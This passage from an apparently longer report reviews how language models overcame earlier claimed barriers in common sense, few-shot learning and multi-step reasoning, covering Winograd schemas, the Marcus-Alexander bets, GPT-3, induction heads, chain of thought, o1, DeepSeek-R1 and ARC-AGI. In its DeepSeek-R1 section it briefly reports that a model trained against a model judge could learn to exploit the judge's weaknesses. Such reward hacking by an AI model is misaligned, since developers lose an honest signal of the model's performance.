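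Leakage of this kind is hard to rule out for any published test. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and others in which scores fell significantly after the experimenters corrected for leaked knowledge, leftover patterns and lax marking. Those experiments tested models trained on labelled examples, so they don't measure how much the same problems inflated the scores of later models that needed no such training.

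Kocijan and colleagues concluded that models had largely overcome the challenge but that common sense remained unsolved. A large object won't fit in a small container, whether the object is a trophy, a picture on a page or milk in a bottle. A model might use this fact to interpret a pronoun but fail to use it when planning how to load a van. Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped to develop the challenge, and they and their co-authors, including Marcus, admitted that they had been wrong to think pronoun problems required common sense. This revision was more honest than those the AI effect usually involves. If the test didn't measure common sense, the rise in scores is poor evidence that scaling produced it, which weakens the optimists' case.

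### LeCun's table

LeCun's doubts were about where common-sense knowledge comes from. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*, 2022), he said that intelligence might well be a kind of statistics, and that training machines to predict missing parts of their data was the best available approach. But he thought people get their background knowledge of the world mostly by observation in the first months of life. This knowledge lets a teenager learn to drive in about 20 hours, and know without trying it that turning towards a cliff is a bad idea. He said the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

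LeCun's best-known example was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains something so obvious, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it from text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months after the interview, could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun's mistake was probably to assume that a model can learn a rule only if a text states it. Many stories mention cups on trays and boxes on carts, and these stories make sense only if the objects move together.

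A correct answer to one famous question doesn't show that a model understands how objects move in general. Describing in words what happens to a cup requires much less detail than predicting its path well enough to catch it. In a March 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun still said that the current type of language model would not acquire an intuitive grasp of physics. He thought learning from video would need new methods because a model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words, but a video can continue in endlessly many ways, and he said nobody knew how to represent them properly.

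### Marcus and Alexander on lists of failures

Marcus's January 2020 article listed simple prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. In one, he put one cookie on each of four plates, and GPT-2 gave the total as 24. In August 2020 he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

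In June 2022 Alexander tried many of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It gave good answers to between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them. He scored it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Its answers now had four cookies on the plates and the drinker taking a careful sip, but they still had a lawyer with stained trousers going to court in a bathing suit. Alexander also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data. He accepted that language models might lack some essential part of intelligence, but argued that these failures were not evidence of such a gap if the next model could fix them.

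In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that the models now gave more correct answers but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they had more data about how people use words but still had no model of the world. His best objection was that Alexander had retested only the prompts that an older model had failed, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. Davis reran the full GPT-3 list and found a much smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse.

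The comparison is also weaker evidence about scale than Alexander thought. He described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which was GPT-3 with further training on human demonstrations and ratings. Human feedback therefore probably did more than size to fix the failures on the second list. In one of Alexander's own experiments, the model went wrong when he asked it to continue a story about keys left in a pub, but answered correctly when he asked directly where the keys were. The model already had the relevant knowledge, so human feedback may have helped by training it to treat a prompt as a question to answer.

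The psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had been wrong. But he argued that the main purpose of human language is to express and recognise intentions, while GPT-3 only extended text. He pointed out that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use its successors for both, so this is no longer a good argument.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, but he doubted that the failures would continue forever. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and a child's mistakes don't show that she will never reason like an adult. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would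 make few or no embarrassing errors on such questions, perhaps beating a ten-year-old.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus accepted two other bets on Alexander's list. Alexander gave a 66% chance that AGI would arrive without a shift to the kind of symbolic systems Marcus favours, and a 40% chance that it would need no paradigm shift at all. Marcus gave a 90% chance that a shift was necessary. Neither bet can be settled until people agree that AGI exists.

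### The bet on pictures

Alexander did win a related bet. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. If he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might wear the lipstick. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that the mistakes showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world. They bet $100 on whether an image generator could get at least three of five such prompts right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

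According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the best system managed none of the five in June 2022. Alexander claimed victory three months later, but independent evaluators accepted only one. They accepted two in January 2024. By June 2025 GPT-4o had got all five right, and Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won. He was right that the problem would be solved, but it took three years instead of a few months. It also took more than scaling up DALL-E 2, since GPT-4o produced images as part of the language model itself.

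Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted the result but denied that five public prompts showed a general ability. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had found a longer prompt that GPT-4o couldn't follow, but he compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. Both explanations fit the failures, but they differ on whether planning a picture in stages and checking each part would solve the problem or new failures would keep appearing.

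### The verdict in late 2026

| Claim or test | Date | When models passed | Time taken | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019, near human level | 8 years | Transformers, more pretraining and practice problems |
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | January 2020 | Mostly by June 2022 | About 2½ years | A network over 100 times larger, then human feedback |
| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts | August 2020 | Partly by June 2022 | Under 2 years | Probably human feedback |
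| LeCun's table | January 2022 | March 2023 | 14 months | A newer model with human feedback |
| Vitor's image prompts | June 2022 | June 2025 | 3 years | Image generation within a language model |

Critics who said that models trained mainly on text could not answer everyday questions were wrong. Scale was important, but the GPT-2 prompts are perhaps the only case where it was clearly the main cause. The claim that models lack a reliable understanding of the physical world is still open, partly because critics can always look for harder examples. The trouble AI systems had managing real cafés and shops in 2026 is relevant, but poor planning or memory could also explain it. Marcus, however, set a deadline for one version of his claim in 2025, when he predicted that simple failures at combining parts into wholes would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

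## Few-shot learning: the claims, the tests and what changed

People can often learn a new concept from one example. Someone who has seen one Segway will recognise another. Neural networks of the 2010s usually needed thousands of examples, and some cognitive scientists argued that these networks lacked ingredients of human learning that more data alone might not supply.

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this argument into a test in 2015. Their Omniglot collection has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. In the best-known task, a program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. In the full challenge, the program must also split a character into pen strokes, draw new versions of it, and invent new characters, both for a given alphabet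 and with no alphabet specified.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represented each character as a short procedure for drawing it. It built characters from simpler strokes (compositionality), modelled how a hand produces them (causality), and used its experience of other alphabets to learn new characters faster (learning to learn). Their 2019 paper, *The Omniglot challenge*, reports an error rate of 3.3% for BPL, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network of 2015. When BPL drew new versions of a character, judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

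Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, extended the argument beyond handwriting. They added infants' basic grasp of physical objects and other people's goals, and quick ways of using that knowledge. In one of their examples, a neural network that had practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two. Improved networks later reached 96% of the player's score, but they still needed far more practice.

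Lake and colleagues were agnostic about whether these ingredients are innate or come from experience, and did not claim that engineers must build them in. One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a person brings years of experience to a new game, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines therefore also needed to bring rich prior knowledge to new tasks. Pretraining on internet text is one way to supply that knowledge. By 2019 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had gone a little further, calling BPL's built-in assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from limited background experience.

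### What GPT-3 did with examples

In 2020 developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether GPT-3 could do a new task with only a handful of examples in its context window and no change to its weights. They gave it each task in up to three ways. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction or the bare question, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

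| Test | Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

The TriviaQA score was higher than that of a fine-tuned system that could look up documents, which got 68.0%.

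OpenAI trained eight versions of the network, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest version's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest version's by 10. Across 42 tests, average scores rose faster with size when the network was given several examples than when it was given none. The versions had broadly the same design and each trained on 300 billion tokens, so size was the main difference between them. These results are therefore better evidence for scaling than most of the progress on common sense, where developers changed several things at once.

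*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behaviour as mostly absent in GPT-2. On another set of factual questions, GPT-2 scored only 4%, while GPT-3 scored 29.9% when given examples. That comparison is less controlled, because GPT-3 was also trained on more varied text.

It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples. They might teach it a new task or only show it which familiar task the user wants, and Brown and colleagues left this open. LAMBADA looks more like the second case. Without examples, a model can't know that exactly one word should follow, so it may begin a longer continuation that also makes sense. A single example apparently didn't make this clear, since it lowered the score. On TriviaQA, the answers had to be in the weights already. GPT-3's results on tasks designed to require quick adaptation, such as using an unfamiliar word in a sentence after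 one definition, are somewhat better evidence that it learned from the examples. But it still struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even with examples.

### How in-context learning arose without a designer

Pretraining adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it, given the earlier tokens. The loss is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next.

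Suppose a web page lists English words with their French translations. A model that infers from the first nine lines that this is a translation list will predict the tenth translation better, and so have a lower loss. Training therefore favours weights that infer the task from the context. Gwern described this pressure and suggested that GPT-2 had been too small, or had trained too little, to find such a general procedure. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, point out that the model sees each correct answer one step after predicting it, so it benefits from using that answer at once.

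In-context learning also depends on the kind of text used for training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that it emerges when items appear in bursts and many kinds of item are rare. For example, a minor character's name may occur 30 times in one chapter of a novel and almost nowhere else, so looking back through the chapter helps prediction more than storing the name permanently. The effect was stronger when an item's meaning changed between contexts.

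In the study's initial experiments, models that learned in context did not also learn well through their weights. Large language models can evidently do both, since GPT-3 recalled trivia from its weights and also improved when given examples. In the study, such data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, so the design of the network mattered as well as the amount of training. Recurrent networks can learn in context if researchers train them on exercises built for the purpose, an approach Irie and Lake trace back to 2001. GPT-3 was new in that it gained this ability from ordinary text rather than from such exercises.

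Researchers have also found part of the mechanism inside the network. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads in different layers that together continue a pattern. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat" again. One head marks each token with information about the token before it. The other, called an induction head, uses these marks to find what followed "cat" last time and raises the probability of "sat". This also works for sequences that never occurred in training, because the heads match repeated tokens regardless of which words they are.

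*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested whether models depend on these heads, using artificial token sequences whose structure the models could learn only from the context. With all the induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The artificial sequences suit induction heads especially well, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads account for everything a large model does with examples.

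The mechanism also helps explain why bursts matter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads take longer to emerge when the training context is longer, and suggested that bursts help by putting related items closer together.

### What scale did not solve

GPT-3 worked only with text, so its success did not extend to the original character task. According to Lake and colleagues, the best neural network in 2019 under the original conditions had an error rate of 7.3%, about twice BPL's. Other networks had lower error rates, but on easier versions of the task or with extra training characters made by rotating the originals.

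Polis and Ilin (2021) then solved the one-shot classification task in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, using a small network that examined two images and compared their parts. It got 97.5% right after training on the original 964 practice characters, and 100% when it could assume that each of the 20 test drawings matched a different character. People had scored 95.5%. The improvement came from a design suited to comparing images, a mild form of built-in structure, and had little to do with scale. Trained on only five alphabets, the network scored 79%, while BPL scored 95.8%. Adding rotated characters raised the network's score to 95.1%.

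The wider challenge of getting one model to both recognise and draw characters lasted longer. In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz (2024) judged that neural networks had become nearly optimal at recognition, but that researchers had had limited success in getting one model to do both. They also objected to calling a system a one-shot learner if it had first practised on hundreds of other characters, a standard that would exclude people too.

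A second test measured whether networks could combine familiar parts in new ways. In SCAN, which Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes the hardest version, in which the network is trained on many combinations of "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only by itself. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice", which a child could do immediately.

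*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that standard networks of the time did almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample, and very poorly when they needed this kind of recombination. One explanation is that the networks had learned a real pattern in the training data, where "jump" never combined with anything. Lake and Baroni concluded that the best networks still could not compose systematically, and that this was probably one reason they needed so much data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

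In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves got a standard transformer to do well on SCAN by changing how they trained it. As Irie and Lake describe the method, each exercise gives the meanings of a few words, shows some combinations, and then tests the network on a new combination. The meanings change at random between exercises, so "jump" might stand for action B in one and action C in the next. Memorising the meanings is therefore useless, and the network has to learn them from the examples in each exercise. The trained network also did well on COGS, another test of composition, and in a side-by-side comparison it combined instructions much as people did.

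This result counts against the view that networks need special symbolic machinery to combine ideas. It supports scaling less strongly, because researchers designed the exercises around the ability that networks lacked. Irie and Lake caution that such practice probably won't carry over to very different problems, and that creating the exercises usually takes human ingenuity.

### A precedent for continual learning

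Few-shot learning is the closest precedent for continual learning among the earlier barriers, because it is a form of learning. A model might answer questions about trophies and suitcases from stored knowledge, but to use a newly defined word it has to learn the meaning from the context. This ability also improved as models got larger, though nobody had designed a mechanism for it, which supports Gwern's view of what scale can do.

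Few-shot learning is a weaker precedent for critics being wrong, because Lake and his colleagues had listed learning to learn among their ingredients and allowed that a machine might acquire the ingredients from experience. GPT-3 fits that part of their account fairly well. It also needed 300 billion tokens of pretraining before it could learn a new task from ten examples.

Few-shot learning differs from continual learning mainly because GPT-3 retained nothing it learned from its prompt. The explanation of how in-context learning arose also gives some reason to doubt that more of the same training will produce lasting improvement. The loss rewarded GPT-3 for using earlier tokens in the same 2,048-token window, but not for doing a job better next month because of what happened this month.

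Irie and Lake draw a more hopeful conclusion from problems of this kind. They argue that networks often fail at something because their training neither rewards it nor lets them practise it. Catastrophic forgetting is one of their examples. Ordinary training on a second task measures performance only on that task, so it doesn't penalize a network for forgetting the first. Irie and other colleagues trained a network on exercises in which it saw examples of one task, then of another, and had to answer questions about both. Its memory had a fixed size, so it could not keep every example. It learned to retain both tasks on a standard test with handwritten digits, where hand-designed methods had failed.

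That test is tiny compared with an office job, and an exercise covering six months of work would be much harder to build. But the method resembles the scheme of inner and outer loops that Amodei mentioned, and it wouldn't need an entirely new type of network. The few-shot record therefore supports the hope that developers can train models to learn continually more than the hope that larger models will do so without being trained to.

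Patel's forecast that continual learning will arrive gradually rests on the same precedent. In the essay that Grilo reposted, he also expected one company to make some initial progress and its rivals to work out the method by using the product, then improve on it slightly. He therefore doubted that the first company to succeed would gain a runaway lead.

The GPT-3 results support the idea of gradual improvement. Given examples, even the version with 2.7 billion weights, less than twice the size of GPT-2, beat the previous LAMBADA record, set by a model with 17 billion. In-context learning was already useful well below GPT-3's full size, so it arrived less suddenly than a comparison of only GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests. But developers could improve it gradually because they already had a weak version that got better as models grew, so Patel's comparison holds only if continual learning has a similar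 starting point.

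## Multi-step reasoning: the claims, the tests and what changed

A school word problem may need only addition and multiplication, but the solver has to choose each operation and carry its result into the next step. Language models were bad at this in 2021, and two groups of researchers calculated that no realistic increase in size would make models of the same kind good at it. Their warnings are easier to judge than most warnings about common sense because they include numbers that readers can check against later results.

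### The warnings of 2021

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the problems, and accuracy rose with size. They estimated, by what they admitted was a naive extension of that trend, that a model would need about 10¹⁶ weights to get 80% right, nearly 60,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

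Multi-step reasoning is difficult partly because errors multiply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get through eight steps without a mistake only about 43% of the time. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that language models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong early rarely ended up correct. As a partial remedy, they had one model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the one most likely to be right. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

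Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, were more pessimistic. Their test, MATH, has 12,500 problems from high school competitions. In a trial with 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion weights and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, so each tenfold increase added about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, a model would need about 26 more tenfold increases to reach 40%, which is how they arrived at an estimate of 10³⁵ weights. They concluded that scaling alone would be "impractical" and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

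Google's PaLM model soon provided a rough check on this estimate. It had 540 billion weights, 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2, so the trend implied a score of about 10%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the GPT-2 models had been trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM was given only four worked examples. PaLM's scores also rose faster with size than GPT-2's, from 1.5% with 8 billion weights to 8.8% with 540 billion. But even if that steeper trend had continued, with each tenfold increase in size adding the same number of percentage points, a score of 40% would have required more than 10¹⁹ weights.

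### Writing out the steps

Evidence from 2021 was mixed on whether writing out their working helps models. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems after training on full solutions, but only 5.2% after training to give the answer directly. On the harder MATH problems, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse if they wrote a solution before answering.

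*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tried the idea on larger models. It put eight example problems in the context window, each with the intermediate steps written out, and left the weights unchanged. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and GPT-3's from 15.6% to 46.9%. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported large gains from adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer, with no examples. The models evidently had some of the ability already, and ordinary prompts had not brought it out.

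Wei and colleagues tested three explanations:

- The extra tokens might help by giving the model more time to compute. They had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary prompts.
- The steps might help only by remind the model of relevant facts. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, it again gained almost nothing.
- The model might need only the equation. Writing the equation alone helped with one-step and two-step problems but not much with GSM8K.

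The benefit therefore seems to come from working through the problem in words and using each result in the next step.

This worked only in large models. Writing out the steps lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and clear gains appeared at around 100 billion. One question asked how many six-inch pieces a person can cut from four feet of wire. The 62-billion-weight version of PaLM multiplied four by six and answered 24, while the 540-billion-weight version first converted the feet to inches and correctly answered eight. On such problems, larger models did little better than smaller ones with ordinary prompts, but much better when they wrote out the steps.

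### Training on mathematical text

Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed that training data could substitute for model size. After extra training on mathematics exercises, a model with 0.1 billion weights did about as well on MATH as a fine-tuned model 130 times larger.

Lewkowycz and colleagues applied this on a much larger scale. They continued PaLM's training on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas intact. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6% on MATH, compared with PaLM's 8.8%. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion weights, beat the largest PaLM, scoring 14.1%.

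They also had Minerva solve each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. A problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so correct solutions tend to agree with each other more often than mistaken ones do. Voting this way raised the MATH score to 50.3%, and a similar vote gave 78.5% on GSM8K. Minerva had passed 40% on MATH 15 months after the warning about that benchmark, and had nearly reached 80% on GSM8K eight months after the one about GSM8K. Both results came from a model with 540 billion weights.

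*TinyGSM* (December 2023) reports that a model with only 1.3 billion weights scored 81.5% on GSM8K with the help of a verifier like Cobbe's. This result understates the scale the task needs, because GPT-3.5 wrote the small model's training problems and solutions. But it shows that the estimate of 10¹⁶ weights applied to one way of training and using a model, and had little to do with how hard the problems were.

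### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, combined written steps with RL. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 60.3%. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the best American high school students, o1 scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI did more RL and let the model think longer about each problem. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, which Cobbe and colleagues had said models could not do.

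OpenAI didn't publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one four months later. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers start from a pretrained model and give it problems in mathematics, code and logic that a computer can mark. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward if its final answer is right, plus another for using the requested format. Training then compares each solution's reward, *rᵢ*, with those of the whole group:

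Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 solutions use the right format, and four are correct and earn one extra point. Each correct solution then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Solutions in which the model checks its work are more often right, so checking becomes more common, even though nobody marks the individual steps or shows the model how to reason.

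The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. During training, its solutions grew much longer, and it wrote "wait" and reconsidered steps far more often. The gain in score is better evidence of RL's effect than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, because both R1-Zero scores come from the same network, before and after RL.

The method still depended on scale. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%. DeepSeek's base model could solve enough problems to start learning because it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages it trained on also contained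 answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of its reasoning from them.

The researchers attributed their success to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute. They had no reliable check for tasks such as writing. When another model judged the answers, the model in training could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so they limited this kind of RL to a few hundred steps. The case is therefore limited evidence about continual learning, because an employer's comments on a transcript are much more like a judgement of writing than the answer to an AIME problem.

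| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with written steps (PaLM, 2022) | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Training on mathematical text (Minerva, 2022) | MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| Most common of 64 answers (Minerva, 2022) | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| RL and longer thinking (GPT-4o to o1, 2024) | MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| RL and longer thinking (GPT-4o to o1, 2024) | AIME | 9.3% | 74.4% |
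| RL on checkable answers (R1-Zero, 2025) | AIME | 15.6% | 77.9% |

### Chollet's puzzles

Mathematics is an imperfect test of reasoning because a model may have seen thousands of similar problems. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to avoid this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that larger language models would keep failing at these puzzles because they mostly reapply memorised patterns, whereas each puzzle has its own rule.

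For four years the results supported Chollet. On ARC-AGI, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. An early version of o1 reached 18%, according to *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked o1's training in reasoning, scored 14% in about a tenth of the time. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It expected such systems to keep struggling with problems that need entirely new reasoning, and said that AGI still required new ideas.

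Three months later OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). Chollet, who had set the test in advance, called the result a surprising and important jump and said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chollet did not think the result vindicated scaling. In his post he described o3 as searching through possible programs, written in ordinary language as chains of thought, with the base model guiding the search. On this reading, he was right that a larger model answering directly would fail, and OpenAI succeeded by adding something new. But he was partly guessing about how o3 worked. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on the AIME by writing one long chain of thought, with no separate search procedure. So o3's "search" may just be a model trying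 an idea, rejecting it and trying another.

The o3 result also needs some qualification. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested. Willison noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC-AGI-1 was also easier to solve by brute force than its low scores suggested, since ARC Prize estimated that programs with no AI could solve at least half of it by trying enough possibilities. Greenblatt had reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checking them against the examples, so GPT-4o's 5% was partly a result of how people were using it.

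Chollet's group was already preparing a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, he expected from early tests that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a lot of compute, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. The original puzzles no longer distinguish between the best models. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, and the organisation has since turned to interactive tasks in ARC-AGI-3.

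### Whether the reasoning is real

Some researchers accept the scores but doubt that they reflect general reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave models puzzles that they could make harder step by step, for example by adding disks to a stack that the model had to move. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers took as evidence of a fundamental limitation.

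*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the study had mistaken limits on how much the models could write for limits on how well they could reason. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and others required answers so long that they reached the models' output limits. The reply also argued that a problem with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. Its human author credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

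Arithmetic supports that last point. In the disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows the method and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It will complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error about 36% of the time, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks less than once in 3,000 attempts. A sudden collapse can therefore come from rare slips in a long answer, even if the model's understanding hasn't changed. However, a careful person would notice and correct slips, so the study may still have found a real weakness in reliability.

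The chain-of-thought experiments suggest that the written steps helped the model reach its answers, because accuracy fell considerably when the steps were replaced with dots or moved after the answer. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was correct in 48. They still left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". But in June 2025, after reading o3's chains of thought, Patel wrote that it was plainly reasoning, because it broke problems down and corrected itself when an approach wasn't working.

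Later results in mathematics make it hard to believe that models' reasoning has a low ceiling. OpenAI had already said in 2024 that the best models did too well on GSM8K and MATH for either test to tell them apart. *MathNet* (2026), which collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, still left models some room to improve in April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Developers have since released stronger models, and by November Patel was describing GPT-6 as able to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Attention has moved from exam questions with known answers to problems that mathematicians have not solved. These successes don't show that a model can carry out thousands of routine steps without a mistake, or that it reasons equally well where nobody can check the answer.

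### How large a change it was

Amodei's description of reasoning as "just" RL is fair in some respects. The networks remained transformers, developers still pretrained them on text, and DeepSeek's rule for rewarding solutions can be stated in one sentence. Cobbe and colleagues had most of the ingredients in 2021, when they trained models on written steps, sampled many solutions and used correct answers as a training signal. But making GPT-3 larger would not have been enough to produce o1, and OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pretraining.

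A method can also look small in hindsight and still be slow to develop. Patel counted two years from GPT-4 to o1 (closer to 18 months, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023) and noted that the work took a lot of engineering, debugging and discarding of other ideas. He concluded that people were underestimating how long it would take to solve harder problems, such as getting models to operate a computer reliably.

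The warnings of 2021 were right that scale alone would not be enough. PaLM did roughly as badly on MATH as the trend implied, and the large gains came after researchers changed how models wrote their answers, the text they were trained on and what training rewarded. These were the kind of new algorithms Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for. Neither group gave a date for the remedy, so neither was wrong about its timing. But it would have been a mistake to treat 10³⁵ weights as a measure of how far away the ability was, because models passed 40% on MATH in 15 months and 90% in three and a half years.

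## How far past successes support a prediction about the next one

Models overcame the three earlier barriers by different means. The table below pairs an early claim or test for each ability with the first result that clearly answered it.

| | Common sense | Few-shot learning | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or test | 2011 (Winograd schemas) | 2015 (Omniglot) | 2021 (GSM8K and MATH) |
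| Fall | 2019 (RoBERTa) | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2024 (o1) |
| Time taken | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Scale | Helped a lot | Main cause | Necessary but not enough |
| Data | More text, then 40,000 practice problems | More and more varied text | Mathematical text and worked solutions |
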